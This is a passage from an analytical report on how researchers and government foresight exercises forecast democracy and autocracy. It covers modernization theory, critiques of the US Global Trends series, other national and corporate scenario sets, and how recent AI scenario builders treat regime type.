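A small calculation shows that the second process is enough by itself. Suppose every autocracy, rich or poor, has a 2 percent chance each year of becoming a democracy. Suppose also that a democracy's yearly chance of collapse is 6 percent in poor countries and 0.2 percent in rich ones. In the long run, the share of countries that are democracies settles at the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

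- Poor countries: 2 / (2 + 6) = 25 percent
- Rich countries: 2 / (2 + 0.2) = about 91 percent

Most rich countries end up democratic, although in this example income never causes a dictatorship to fall.

Przeworski and Limongi examined 135 countries from 1950 to 1990 and found mainly this second process. Democracies with an income per head below $1,000, in 1985 dollars, lasted about eight years on average. No democracy collapsed above $6,055, the income Argentina had reached shortly before its coup in 1976. Dictatorships fell most often at middle incomes, and the richest were again quite stable. If this is right, growth would help a democratic China survive but would not make China democratic.

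The survival claim now looks less secure too. Hungary and Türkiye, which V-Dem now classes as autocracies, are far richer than Argentina was. Przeworski and Limongi defined democracy more narrowly, by whether rulers face contested elections they can lose, so they might not have counted either case as a collapse.

Carles Boix and Susan Stokes defended the older view in *Endogenous Democratization* (2003). They argued that by 1950, many of the countries that growth could make democratic had already become so. The rich dictatorships that remained were an unusual group, so a study starting then would find little effect. Boix and Stokes extended the data back to the mid-nineteenth century and found that higher income made a transition to democracy much more likely before 1950 and somewhat more likely afterwards. They suggested that incomes become more equal as countries develop, so the rich have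 less reason to fear what poor voters might take from them.

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and colleagues asked a different question in *Income and Democracy* (2008): does a given country become more democratic when it grows richer? In simplified form, they estimated

democracy now = a × democracy before + b × income before + c + d,

where c is a fixed amount for each country and d a fixed amount for each period. The country term absorbs everything about a country that does not change, such as its colonial history. Without it, b is clearly positive. With it, b is close to zero, so between 1960 and 2000 the countries that grew faster did not become more democratic than those that grew slowly. The researchers concluded that events centuries ago had set some countries on a path towards both wealth and democracy. A method like this can miss an effect that takes several generations, but it is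 damaging to a claim about what happens within a few years of passing a threshold.

A country has a democratic deficit when it is less democratic than its income suggests. If lasting features of the country explain the deficit, the deficit is normal for that country and does not show that pressure for democracy is building.

Daniel Treisman's *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (2015) offers a partial reconciliation, finding that higher income does make democratization more likely, but mostly in the years after a leader leaves office. An established ruler can keep a rich country autocratic for a long time. Xi Jinping became head of the Communist Party in November 2012, a month before the Council published *Global Trends 2030*, and has led it since. On Treisman's account, the relevant test for China will come after Xi leaves office, whatever the country's income was in 2016.

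The dispute does not show that income is irrelevant. But the National Intelligence Council wrote that social science theory supported the idea that democracy advances as incomes rise. By 2012, the three main contributions to the debate over Lipset's claim had been in print for four to fifteen years, and two of them gave evidence against the idea that rising incomes trigger democratization. A fairer summary would have been that rich democracies tend to last, and that researchers disagreed about whether rich autocracies tend to fall.

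### What reviewers of the series found

Before starting *Global Trends 2030*, the Council commissioned an academic study of the four previous editions and printed the main criticisms at the front of the new one. The reviewers thought the Council had been right about the direction of the big changes, such as China's rise and Russia's decline, but had tended to underestimate their speed. They wanted more on crises, on the role of the United States, and on ideology, which they admitted was a "frustratingly fuzzy concept". They had in mind smaller shifts in outlook that change how people behave, and did not expect a new doctrine on the scale of fascism or communism.

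This was good advice for anyone judging the future of democracy. Incomes and age structures change slowly, and analysts can project them fairly well, but voters' tolerance for a leader who attacks judges or journalists can change within one or two elections, as it did in several countries in the decade after 2012. The Council answered the complaint about the United States with a chapter on American power abroad, a different subject from how Americans choose and restrain their leaders.

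Parts of the new volume also soon became outdated. In 2012 the Council thought the great powers had too much at stake to fight one another. By 2016 the volume's principal author, Mathew Burrows, had moved to the Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington. He described a worst case in which China, Russia and their partners opposed the United States, Europe and Japan, and conflict was "almost inevitable".

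In *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015*, the journalist Pavgi credited the 2000 edition with foreseeing China's military rise and the spread of loosely organised terrorist networks in badly governed states. The Council had also discussed a possible Iraqi nuclear weapon by 2015, but no active programme was found after the 2003 invasion. Its only statement about Russian politics was that the quality of governance was an open question, which no event could contradict. David Gordon, one of the main authors, told Pavgi that the volume explored possible changes and was never a set of predictions.

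*What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (Defense One, 2020) found the Council's 2004 edition, *Mapping the Global Future*, prescient in some ways and far off in others. One of the series' better judgements on regime type was that edition's warning that recent democratic gains might be partly reversed by 2020, above all in the former Soviet Union and South-East Asia. Thailand's army seized power in 2006 and again in 2014, and Russia became steadily more repressive. Burrows led the work on both the 2004 edition and the more hopeful *Global Trends 2030* (2012), so a change of principal author does not explain the difference in tone. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which the Council cited as support in the 2012 edition, may explain more of it.

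Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring experts' predictions, wanted forecasts that could be proved wrong more clearly. In a 2012 article, which The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* reprinted in part, they said that most experts do barely better than chance even five years ahead, and doubted that anyone could do much better than chance at fifteen to twenty years. Their examples include two predictions about regimes. The first edition of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends*, in 1997, predicted that North Korea would be transformed within fifteen years, which did not happen. The Council also correctly predicted that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010, but an American-led invasion removed him, so the success is little evidence of how well the analysts understood Iraqi politics.

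They proposed that the Council attach explicit probabilities to testable claims. A common way to score these is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the Council had given a democratic China by 2030 a 10 percent chance, and China had stayed autocratic, the penalty would be 0.01. At 60 percent, it would be 0.36. One score means little, but fifty would show whether the Council's "often" and "unlikely" matched what happened.

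In Duck of Minerva's *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), Jon Western, a scholar of international relations, questioned whether small gains in accuracy would help policymakers, who have their own views of the future and may not read the reports. He added that a good warning can prompt a government to prevent the event, so that the warning then counts as a bad forecast, and that better methods might give leaders false confidence. He valued the exercise mainly because it makes analysts state their assumptions about the present. Horowitz and Tetlock had partly anticipated his objections. They argued that when a government spends billions of dollars based on such judgements, even a slim chance of improving them justifies spending a few million on experiments. Western's point about prevention is also weaker for regime change than for, say, terrorism, since Washington has little control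 over whether China or Saudi Arabia holds elections.

In *Assessing Futures Intelligence*, Wirtz and George (2022) reviewed the forecasts in *Global Trends 2025*, which the National Intelligence Council published in 2008, and identified several analytical biases that had shaped the report. They observed that scholars and practitioners had spent relatively little time finding out why some long-range estimates succeed and others fail. George had been a National Intelligence Officer, so this criticism came partly from inside the profession.

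### The 2040 scenarios after five years

The Council dated some of the events in the five scenarios of *Global Trends 2040*. Only a few of those dates are early enough to assess, and if an event in one scenario did not happen, that does not mean the whole set of scenarios failed.

| Scenario | Event | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Renaissance of Democracies* | China completes its crackdown on Hong Kong in 2022 | Largely correct, though Hong Kong passed a further security law in 2024 |
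| *Renaissance of Democracies* | China is in the middle-income trap by 2029 | Doubtful: the forecasts that StatisticsTimes lists give $17,862 per head in 2029 at market exchange rates, against a World Bank threshold for high income of about $14,000 |
| *A World Adrift* | A slow vaccine rollout, after which many economies never fully recover | Mostly wrong for rich countries, closer to the truth for many poor ones |
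| *A World Adrift* | China has the world's largest economy by 2030 | Already true at purchasing power parity; unlikely at market exchange rates |
| *A World Adrift* | China forces Taiwan into talks by 2035 | Too early to judge |

The Hong Kong entry shows little foresight, because Beijing had already imposed a national security law on the city in June 2020 and approved an overhaul of its elections in March 2021, the month the Council published. The entry on the size of China's economy can be compared with the 2012 edition, in which the Council also expected China to overtake the United States a few years before 2030. The forecasts behind the table imply a Chinese economy of about $27 trillion in 2030 at market exchange rates, and the American economy had already reached about $30 trillion in 2025. Reviewers had told the Council that it kept underestimating China's rise, but it then overestimated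 that rise as measured by the size of the economy.

The vaccines are a better test of the causal reasoning in *Renaissance of Democracies*. Rich countries got effective vaccines quickly, as in the scenario's first step, but democracy has so far declined. Nord and colleagues identified ten new countries in decline in 2025, including the United Kingdom, Italy, Croatia, Slovakia and Slovenia, and the United States had its largest one-year fall on record. The Council did not expect public trust to recover until later, so the scenario could still come true. But the Council would need to explain why democracy declined after a scientific success that it expected to rebuild confidence in government.

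### How far ahead can anyone see a regime change?

Statistical models provide a benchmark for how accurate forecasts can be over shorter periods. The best known, from *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010) by Jack Goldstone and colleagues, used data from 1955 to 2003 to predict civil wars, genocides and sudden collapses of governments two years ahead. It has only four variables: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. It distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with over 80 percent accuracy.

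Regime type was the strongest of the four. Partial democracies were in the greatest danger when their politics had split into hostile factions, each pursuing its own group's interests at the expense of the rest. Their odds of instability were more than thirty times those of a full autocracy. This supports the Council's concern about mid-range regimes but suggests that its band was too wide, because a score between 5 and 15 does not distinguish countries with such factions from those without.

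When instability is rare, even a model with 80 percent accuracy will also produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 4 of 160 countries will become unstable, and that a model correctly classifies 80 percent of both the unstable and the stable ones. It would flag about 3 of the 4, along with about 31 countries that stay stable, so fewer than one in ten warnings would be right. These warnings are a reasonable basis for deciding which countries to watch, but not for writing a scenario in which a particular government falls.

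*The Future Is a Moving Target* (2020), by Drew Bowlsby, Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, re-examined the model and found that its predictive power varied a good deal over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the period that Goldstone and colleagues had used to test the model, and was relatively poor in later years. The Arab uprisings, which struck autocracies that the model rated as fairly safe, did not fully explain the drop. Models of non-violent uprisings and armed conflict had similar problems. The researchers concluded that the causes of instability change over time. One of them, Jonathan Moyer, directed the centre that maintains International Futures, the model behind the democratic deficits.

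The relationship between instability and a country's income, age structure and Polity score changed within about fifteen years. This is a bigger problem for twenty-year forecasts than missing data, because a forecaster who knew all those facts about every country's future would still need the relationship to stay the same.

In most years, the best simple forecast is that nothing changes. According to the V-Dem investigators' commentary, 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change on the Liberal Democracy Index in 2025. A forecast of no change everywhere would have been right for about 98 percent of countries, but it would have missed the American fall from 0.75 to 0.57. Over longer periods, change becomes more likely. If 2.2 percent of countries changed significantly each year, and each was equally likely to do so, over a third would have changed at least once after twenty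 years. A planner can therefore expect a good deal of regime change by the mid-2040s without knowing which countries will change.

Even the usual outcome of a decline is less clear than the Council suggested in 2021. The figure it cited, that 60 of 75 declining democracies became autocracies, matches one in Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg's *A Third Wave of Autocratization Is Here* (2019). That suggests an eroding democracy will probably collapse. Yet Nord and colleagues, including Lindberg, now report that about 70 percent of the declines in the current global wave have been "U-turns", meaning that democratization followed within five years.

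The two figures measure different things. Lührmann and Lindberg counted only declines that began in democracies, and asked whether democracy broke down. The newer figure also covers declines that began in autocracies, and it counts a country as a U-turn even if it lost its democracy before regaining it. Of the ten countries with U-turns under way in 2025, five had avoided a breakdown and three had lost their democracy but soon restored it, so the older measure would count those three as failures.

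Some of the reversals are also weak or short-lived. Tunisia's score rose when elections resumed after President Kais Saied seized extra powers in 2021, but most parties boycotted those elections, and the score has since fallen again. Zambia still counts as a U-turn even though it is sliding back into autocracy. So the newer figure does not show that 70 percent of eroding democracies recover. It does make a temporary decline, which would have to come before a democratic revival in the 2030s, more plausible than the 60-of-75 figure would suggest. According to Nord and colleagues, most U-turns begin around the end of the first electoral cycle, before a government has had time to weaken the courts and the electoral authorities. A scenario author could therefore ask whether the opposition wins the next election.

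The V-Dem investigators complain that people often extrapolate and over-interpret current trends, and they distinguish democracy's present course from its future one.

### The end of the series

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, closed the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the National Intelligence Council that wrote *Global Trends*, and cancelled the edition due that year. The *Fact Sheet* that her office (ODNI) issued to explain a wider reorganization says that the group had neglected its purpose and that officials had used it to push a partisan agenda. It also says that her team reviewed a draft of the cancelled edition and concluded that it violated professional standards of analysis to promote political aims "counter to all of the current President's national security priorities."

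Former officials rejected this. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports that they told the New York Times the climate change material had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the series had ever served a political agenda. He called the attack on its staff offensive and said the country might be less prepared for threats such as climate change.

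The official statement accuses the draft of poor analysis and of conflicting with the president's priorities, and these charges need different evidence. Poor analysis would be a good reason to reject a draft, but the fact sheet gives no example of a faulty source, a hidden assumption or an unsupported conclusion. Conflict with the president's priorities is not an analytical fault, because the intelligence agencies' own standards require analysts to work independently of political considerations. Outsiders cannot settle whether the draft was badly argued without seeing it. Earlier volumes give some grounds for criticism, such as vague language and a shaky income threshold, but those are reasons to score the forecasts and improve them.

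The Council still exists, and it worked with the other agencies on the annual threat assessment that ODNI (2026) published in March. That assessment covers dangers to the United States by type and region, but it does not describe alternative futures two decades ahead. No official long-range successor to *Global Trends* appears to have been published by December 2026.

Some of the Council's former forecasters continue this work unofficially. The ninth edition of *Top 10 Global Risks*, a yearly list from the Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, draws on their experience at the Council. A yearly list cannot replace a twenty-year study, but this one discusses the United States more freely than the official series could. It includes the use of troops in American cities and deep cuts to research budgets among the sources of global risk.

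## How do other government and corporate foresight exercises treat regime type?

With *Global Trends* cancelled, the closest official equivalent is probably the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), which covers the years to 2055. The European Union, the OECD and several private groups publish their own studies. Hardly any of these studies use regime type as a scenario axis, although most discuss it.

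### The British defence ministry

The UK Ministry of Defence's think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, wrote the seventh edition to give defence planners, other departments and allies a long-term context. The Ministry also expected it to inform the government's Strategic Defence Review. The team, which included staff from Australia, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden, produced more than 60 research papers and consulted over 10,000 people. They also tried using large language models and always checked the results. The Ministry says the findings are not official policy.

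The Ministry identifies six global drivers, including power competition and climate change, and 22 trends under them. None of the trends is about democracy or autocracy. The closest are rising polarisation and rising pressure on traditional governance structures, which can affect democracies and autocracies alike.

Regime type appears instead in one of five "contradictions", pairs of opposing trends that the analysts see happening at the same time. This one pairs growing authoritarianism with growing demand for transparency. In the full edition, *GST 7* (2024), the Ministry reports fewer full democracies, weaker checks on leaders, and tighter state control in China and Russia. It also reports that citizens are better informed and can mobilise more easily, citing the Chinese protests against COVID-19 restrictions as an example. This describes the present fairly, but as a judgement about 2055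 it is hard to prove wrong, because a wave of coups and a wave of successful protests would both fit.

The Ministry treats state capacity as a separate contradiction. Digital tools help governments deliver services and monitor the public, while ageing populations, stretched budgets and organised crime weaken the state. The Ministry points out that democratic and authoritarian governments both took emergency powers during the pandemic. Separating capacity from regime type improves on *Global Trends 2040*, whose scenario of Chinese success combines the two.

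The scenario grid dates from the previous edition and has two axes. The first runs from a world where states hold most of the power to one where they share it with companies, cities and criminal groups, and the second runs from cooperation to competition. A world of cooperating autocracies would therefore fall in the same corner as a world of cooperating democracies.

The Ministry then describes five pathways through this grid, and regime type matters in two of them. In the pathway where the current system endures, a resurgent United States leads the defence of existing institutions, and other countries find open, democratic societies more and more attractive. Planners can watch for more students choosing universities in democratic countries, or for non-aligned states declining to join institutions that authoritarian governments set up. In *Changing spheres of influence*, Western democracies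 struggle while China solves its domestic problems and builds a Eurasian bloc. The Ministry expects the result to be a "value-neutral" world in which countries deal with Beijing for practical reasons.

The first of these two pathways depends on regime type, because the appeal of open societies holds the coalition together. In the second, replacing "Western democracies" with "the United States and its allies" would not change the story. The Ministry also does not explain why Chinese one-party rule would overcome ageing, debt and water scarcity, which it says elsewhere are making continued growth increasingly difficult.

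The full edition observes that open societies attract more talented people than closed ones, and the summary says that technological leadership will depend very much on attracting talent. Together, these claims imply that democracies have an advantage in technology, though the Ministry never quite makes that argument. The mechanism is narrower than the "culture of collaboration" in *Renaissance of Democracies*, and researchers could test it with data on where scientists move. But an open society in this sense need not be a democracy, since Singapore has long attracted skilled foreigners.

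The Ministry expects societies and economies to become dependent on AI, regulators to struggle to keep up, and states to compete fiercely for the lead. Yet the summary's five pathways do not mention AI by name, and technology appears in them mainly as something to regulate, share or set standards for. The pathways differ in who controls the technology but hardly at all in what it can do. Governments reach a global agreement in one, China leads on standards in another, and a network of companies takes over regulation in a third.

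### The OECD and the European Union

The OECD's *Global Scenarios 2035* (2021) is a useful comparison with *Global Trends 2040* because the two appeared only two months apart, as New Security Beat noted, and both were written against the background of the pandemic and disputes between Washington and Beijing. The OECD designed each of its three scenarios to challenge one or two key assumptions about the future. Its foresight unit scanned for changes that could disrupt global collaboration, drew on other OECD departments, and consulted outsiders, starting with a meeting of more than 200 people in October 2020.

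The OECD's scenarios look very different from the American set. In *Multitrack World*, countries belong to separate clusters, not all of which value equality or define it in the same way. In *Virtual Worlds*, everyone has a right to basic internet access, but people with better virtual-reality equipment have an advantage. In *Vulnerable World*, growth driven by innovation worsens inequality, which harms political debate.

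A reader can tell these three worlds apart without knowing which countries hold free elections. The clusters in *Multitrack World* could differ in regime type, but the scenario would also work if they differed in religion or in their rules on data. *Vulnerable World* comes closer to treating politics as an outcome. Innovation produces growth there, as it does in *Renaissance of Democracies*, but the growth divides people instead of restoring public trust. Both accounts could be right if the effect depends on how widely a government spreads the gains, which a democracy or an autocracy could do well or badly.

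Virtual reality distinguishes one of the OECD's scenarios from the others, and was a more natural choice in 2021 than it would be now.

The EU's main long-range study comes from the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), a network of EU institutions. *Global Trends to 2040* (Noonan, Drozd and colleagues, 2024), its fourth report and the most recent it lists, drew on staff from nine institutions and bodies and analysed trends in ten policy areas. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) picks out two themes in the report. One is the connections between the policy areas, and the other is fragmentation, which affects international relations, the world economy and even the spread of technology. Neither theme sorts countries by regime type. ESPAS also says that it does not approach Europe's challenges "through a particular political prism".

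*Reference Foresight Scenarios* (Vesnic Alujevic, Muench and Stoermer, 2023), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, has a narrower subject, the EU's own standing in the world. The scenarios are meant to help organisations prepare for surprises on the scale of the pandemic or Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Because they focus on the EU, the way China or Russia is governed matters only through its effect on Europe.

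### An expert survey

The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) reports a survey of 447 strategists and foresight practitioners from the organisation's network, conducted between 14 November and 5 December 2025. Of the respondents, 44 percent expected the current "democratic recession" to deepen into a depression over the next ten years, 24 percent expected a democratic renaissance, and about a third expected neither.

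The respondents were citizens of 72 countries, but 231 of them were American, four were Indian and one was Chinese. About three quarters were men, and a similar share were over 50, so their answers are better evidence of what older Western experts think than of what experts worldwide think. Nationality matters for some questions. Among respondents from the Global South, 76 percent expected China to be the leading economic power in 2036, compared with 54 percent of the others.

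People who expected a democratic depression were also gloomier about international institutions:

| Institution expected to lose influence by 2036 | Among those expecting a democratic depression | Among those expecting a renaissance |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 77% | 60% |
| UN Security Council | 64% | 53% |
| World Trade Organization | 71% | 48% |
| International Monetary Fund | 50% | 27% |
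| World Bank | 53% | 44% |

With roughly 200 people in the first group and 110 in the second, the gap for the World Bank is small enough to be chance, but the gaps for the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund are too large for that. Matthew Kroenig, who directs the centre that ran the survey, reads the results as a sign that American leadership and the strength of democracy worldwide go together. He points out that the number of people living in liberal democracies grew tenfold during the eighty years of the US-led order. A simpler explanation is that pessimists tend to be pessimistic about everything. In the same survey, 83 percent of those expecting a depression thought the whole world would be worse off in 2036, while 66 percent of those expecting a renaissance thought it would be better off. Both explanations would produce the same pattern, so the survey cannot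 separate them.

Some answers also changed a lot in a single year. The share who expected nobody to use a nuclear weapon within ten years was 52 percent in the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* (2025), which had 357 respondents, and 78 percent a year later. The real ten-year risk is unlikely to have fallen that fast, so either the mood had changed or different people had answered. The figures on democracy could shift for the same reasons.

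On AI, 58 percent of respondents expected artificial general intelligence by 2036, which the Atlantic Council defined as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task". A similar share, 56 percent, thought AI would have a positive effect on global affairs, and 32 percent disagreed. Only 14 percent named job losses and disruption from technology as the biggest threat to prosperity, up from 6 percent a year earlier. The Atlantic Council reports its results on AI and on democracy separately. Someone who expects machines to match people at every task within ten years should probably also expect them to change policing, campaigning and the economy, but it is not clear that respondents had this in mind when they answered the question about democracy.

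### Scenarios from private groups

*Three worlds in 2035*, which Engelke, Lindsay and Saffo also wrote for the Atlantic Council, assumes the opposite of what the National Intelligence Council assumed about repression and innovation. In its *China ascendant* scenario, Xi Jinping repairs the economy by building "an innovation system with Chinese characteristics". The Communist Party rewards entrepreneurs while keeping control of politics. The United States turns inward because of a weak economy and harsh domestic politics. In 2030, after years of sabotage, cyber operations and political influence, Taiwan accepts a settlement with Beijing without a shot being fired.

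The scenario is useful because it makes a planner consider a China that is both repressive and inventive, but it does not explain how the Party would combine the two. An entrepreneur who becomes rich enough to fund newspapers or charities is a potential rival to the Party, and the scenario would be stronger if it covered what happens then. *China ascendant* and *Renaissance of Democracies* show that a scenario author can write a plausible story for either direction of effect.

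In another of their scenarios, *The reluctant international order*, AI is mainly a danger. A doomsday cult uses AI in 2029 to help design a deadlier strain of smallpox, and intelligence services stop the release at the last minute. The United States, China and Russia then support a new agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members include technology companies and scientific bodies as well as governments. Regime type makes no difference to this response because all three governments fear the same pandemic.

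Several newer scenario sets are organised around the distribution of power. The Blavatnik School of Government (2026) at Oxford has four scenarios. In one, nobody replaces the United States as economic leader. The others centre on rival national capitalisms, managed competition between two powers, and a future shaped by technology. The Anna Lindh Foundation's *World Order 2035* (2026) summarises a German study by the Bertelsmann Stiftung and the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research that describes six possible configurations of global power.

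Some companies, such as Shell, write their own scenarios. The World Economic Forum built four scenarios for 2030 to inform business strategy and investment decisions. The scenarios are based on two uncertainties, geopolitics and the adoption of technology. In the Forum's 2025 survey of chief strategy officers, 72 percent named the commercialisation of AI and other emerging technologies as a main influence on business strategy over five years, and 52 percent named geoeconomic fragmentation. A firm deciding where to build a factory needs to know whether it will be able to export from there. How the host country chooses its leaders matters less, unless it affects property rights or the risk of a coup.

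*Futures of the State in the Global South*, from the Institute for Security Studies, treats government as the outcome. Its four scenarios explore how states might be governed over the next two decades under different global conditions, taking account of colonial legacies and of political systems that mix democratic and autocratic features. This approach suits a study of countries that have to adapt to great-power rivalry more than they shape it.

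### Projecting governance from income

Climate researchers have gone further and quantified future governance, because a flood does more harm where the government cannot organise an evacuation. They start from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five scenarios for how the world might develop up to 2100. In SSP1, countries cooperate and growth becomes sustainable. SSP2 continues past trends, SSP3 is a world of regional rivalry, SSP4 one of deep inequality, and SSP5 one of rapid growth powered by fossil fuels. Demographers and economists have projected each country's population, education and income under all five.

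Marina Andrijevic, Jesús Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues added governance in *Governance in Socioeconomic Pathways and Its Role for Future Adaptive Capacity* (2020). They began with the Worldwide Governance Indicators, a set of country scores that the World Bank has compiled since 1996 from surveys and expert assessments. They estimated how these scores had varied with income per head, education and the education gap between men and women. Then they put each pathway's projections for these inputs into the estimated relationship. In simplified form:

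governance = a + b × log(income per head) + c × education − d × education gap

Suppose a country has an income of $4,000 per head and a governance score of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that each doubling of income adds 0.10 to the score and that education stays the same.

| Growth path to 2060 | Income per head in 2060 | Doublings | Governance score in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | $32,000 | 3 | 0.70 |
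| Slow | $8,000 | 1 | 0.50 |

The difference of 0.20 comes entirely from the assumed growth rates, because the calculation doesn't include elections, coups or anti-corruption campaigns. The real projections work the same way, except that they also depend on education. Governance improves quickly in SSP1 and SSP5, where people become richer and better educated, and slowly in SSP3. Andrijevic and colleagues found that weak governance would persist in some countries until about 2050 even on the most optimistic pathway.

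This is reasonable for their purpose, which was to stop climate models from assuming that poor countries could adapt as easily as rich ones. But the researchers took the income projections as given, so a country whose governance stays bad does not grow more slowly as a result. Halvard Buhaug and Jonas Vestby argued in *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (2019) that those projections were too optimistic for many poor and unstable countries. If they are right, the governance scores for the same countries are also too high. International Futures avoids this limitation by letting governance affect growth, but it needs an estimate of that effect, which is also disputed.

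The scores are also a poor measure of regime type. The World Bank's six indicators cover government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law, control of corruption, political stability, and "voice and accountability". Only the last is mainly about elections and political freedoms. An average of such indicators is closer to a measure of state capacity, so Singapore can score very well.

Researchers could apply the same method to democracy by replacing the governance score with, for example, V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index. The result would depend almost entirely on b, the effect of income, which is the subject of the dispute over modernization theory. An estimate from a simple comparison of rich and poor countries would make SSP5 far more democratic than SSP3 by 2100. With the near-zero estimate from Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, income would barely separate the two. A chart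 of the five scenarios would look precise, but the gaps between them in 2100 would mostly reflect the choice of statistical method.

### Who the exercise is for

Writers seem to use regime type differently depending on who employs them, although none of the exercises gives this as a reason. The table covers the five exercises that rely most on scenarios or survey answers about world politics.

| Exercise | Made for | Role of regime type | Direction of effect |
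|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence | One state and its allies | Cause in one pathway, label in another | Openness attracts people and partners |
| OECD | An organisation with 38 member states | Possible label; quality of political debate as an outcome | None assumed for democracy |
| ESPAS | EU institutions | Not an organising theme | None assumed |
| Atlantic Council survey | Policymakers and the public | Outcome | Democratic decline accompanies weaker institutions |
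| Engelke and colleagues | Policymakers and the public | Background condition | Party control is compatible with innovation |

A government writing for its own planners can name its opponents and be frank about its allies. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a contest that sets the United States and its partners against "China, Russia and other authoritarian states". It also warns that inequality and distrust could weaken American democracy.

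International bodies have to satisfy members with different political systems. Members that are autocracies in V-Dem's data for 2025 include Hungary, which belongs to both the EU and the OECD, and Türkiye, which belongs to the OECD. A scenario in which democracies triumph would be awkward to present to those governments. This may help to explain why the OECD's scenarios are about clusters, virtual reality and vulnerability, but their subject matter could explain it equally well. The OECD was studying global collaboration, so it most needed to know whether countries would still work together, which both autocracies and democracies do when it serves their interests.

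Private authors have fewer diplomatic constraints. Engelke and colleagues can name Xi in a story about American decline, and the Atlantic Council can publish a survey alongside commentary that disputes it. In that survey, 58 percent of respondents expected China to become the top economic power. Two Atlantic Council economists, Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, wrote that these respondents were "very likely wrong", at least if the measure is the size of the economy. They calculated that China would not overtake the United States until 2041 at 2025 growth rates.

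## What have AI scenario builders taken from geopolitical foresight?

AI scenario builders have taken methods and a list of countries from geopolitical foresight, but little of its reasoning about regime type. Of eight recent scenario sets, only one, from the AI company Anthropic, separates its futures by whether democracies or autocracies do better. The other seven mostly vary how fast AI improves, how many developers have the best systems, or how much computing capacity each country has.

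Two sets of scenarios can look alike without either having influenced the other. Workshops everywhere teach the two-axis grid, and the United States and China appear in almost every AI scenario because they lead the field. Borrowing is documented only if the authors cite an earlier exercise as a model, name the method they adopted, or include someone who also worked on the earlier exercise. A shared author is the weakest evidence, because people can change jobs without bringing their old methods with them. Any other similarity counts only as a resemblance, which may have a common cause.

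### What separates one future from another

One of the earliest sets of AI scenarios dates from 2023. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an updated edition from the UK Government Office for Science, explains how the set was made. The team worked with over 70 experts and chose five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Two extreme values for each gave 32 combinations. The team checked whether each value was compatible with every other, dropped the combinations that made no sense, and asked experts to vote on the remaining 13, five of which became scenarios.

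The 2026 edition has six uncertainties, because the office now treats job losses separately from adoption. None of the six covers how rulers gain or lose power. The closest is global cooperation, which ranges from rivalry and conflict to shared standards for AI. Relations between two democracies or two autocracies could fall at either end. In *Take-Off*, the scenario with the most capable AI, the United States controls access to the leading systems, China is close behind, and both put safety aside in their arms race. Regime type appears only as a minor outcome. In *Slow Burn*, for instance, hostile states use AI agents to sway voters before elections, and trust in democratic processes erodes.

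Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, wrote five scenarios with two endings each for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They chart the scenarios by the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development in a few hands, mainly to guide readers. According to the Centre's account of the method, the team built the scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions. These include whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and whether at least 20 countries or regions have agreed to binding limits on the most powerful models.

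Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. The team removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, it assumed that Washington and Beijing would not start an arms race unless AI could automate much of AI research, which alone rules out 128 combinations. The team then grouped the rest into about ten stories. None of the nine questions is about regime type.

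*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* presents eight scenarios that Pavel, Ke and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research organisation. A summary on geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them. In *The New '90s*, centralised development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) strengthens the United States while others trail. In *Cold War 2*, decentralised development strengthens US rivals, especially China. In *The Corked Bottle*, a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt development.

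The distinction between centralised and decentralised development describes who builds AI, not whether a country is an autocracy or a democracy. A democracy can put all its researchers into one national project, and companies in an autocracy can compete fiercely. In the two RAND scenarios, centralisation favours the United States and decentralisation favours China, which is the reverse of the usual association of centralisation with autocracy and decentralisation with democracy.

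OpenAI's set is a classic grid. Brannen's *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, written for the company, covers only the next two years and has two drivers, computing capacity and the adoption of AI. DataFunTalk, in *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*, reports that the chart measures both from the American side, which gives this arrangement:

| | US computing capacity relatively low | US computing capacity relatively high |
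|---|---|---|
| US AI widely adopted | *The US Standard* | *America's AI Century* |
| US AI less widely adopted | *Global AI with Chinese Characteristics* | *China's AI+ World* |

China comes out ahead in the bottom row. Brannen's contrast between American free markets and Chinese state planning concerns economic policy. Brannen mentions regime type only once, listing "political volatility inherent to democracies" among the risks to the American lead, along with power shortages and slow permits.

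Anthropic's *2028* (2026) has two scenarios that differ in what the US government does. In the first, it closes the gaps in its export controls on AI chips and stops Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their outputs. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, the US government does not act. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China puts them to use faster, and authoritarian governments shape the rules.

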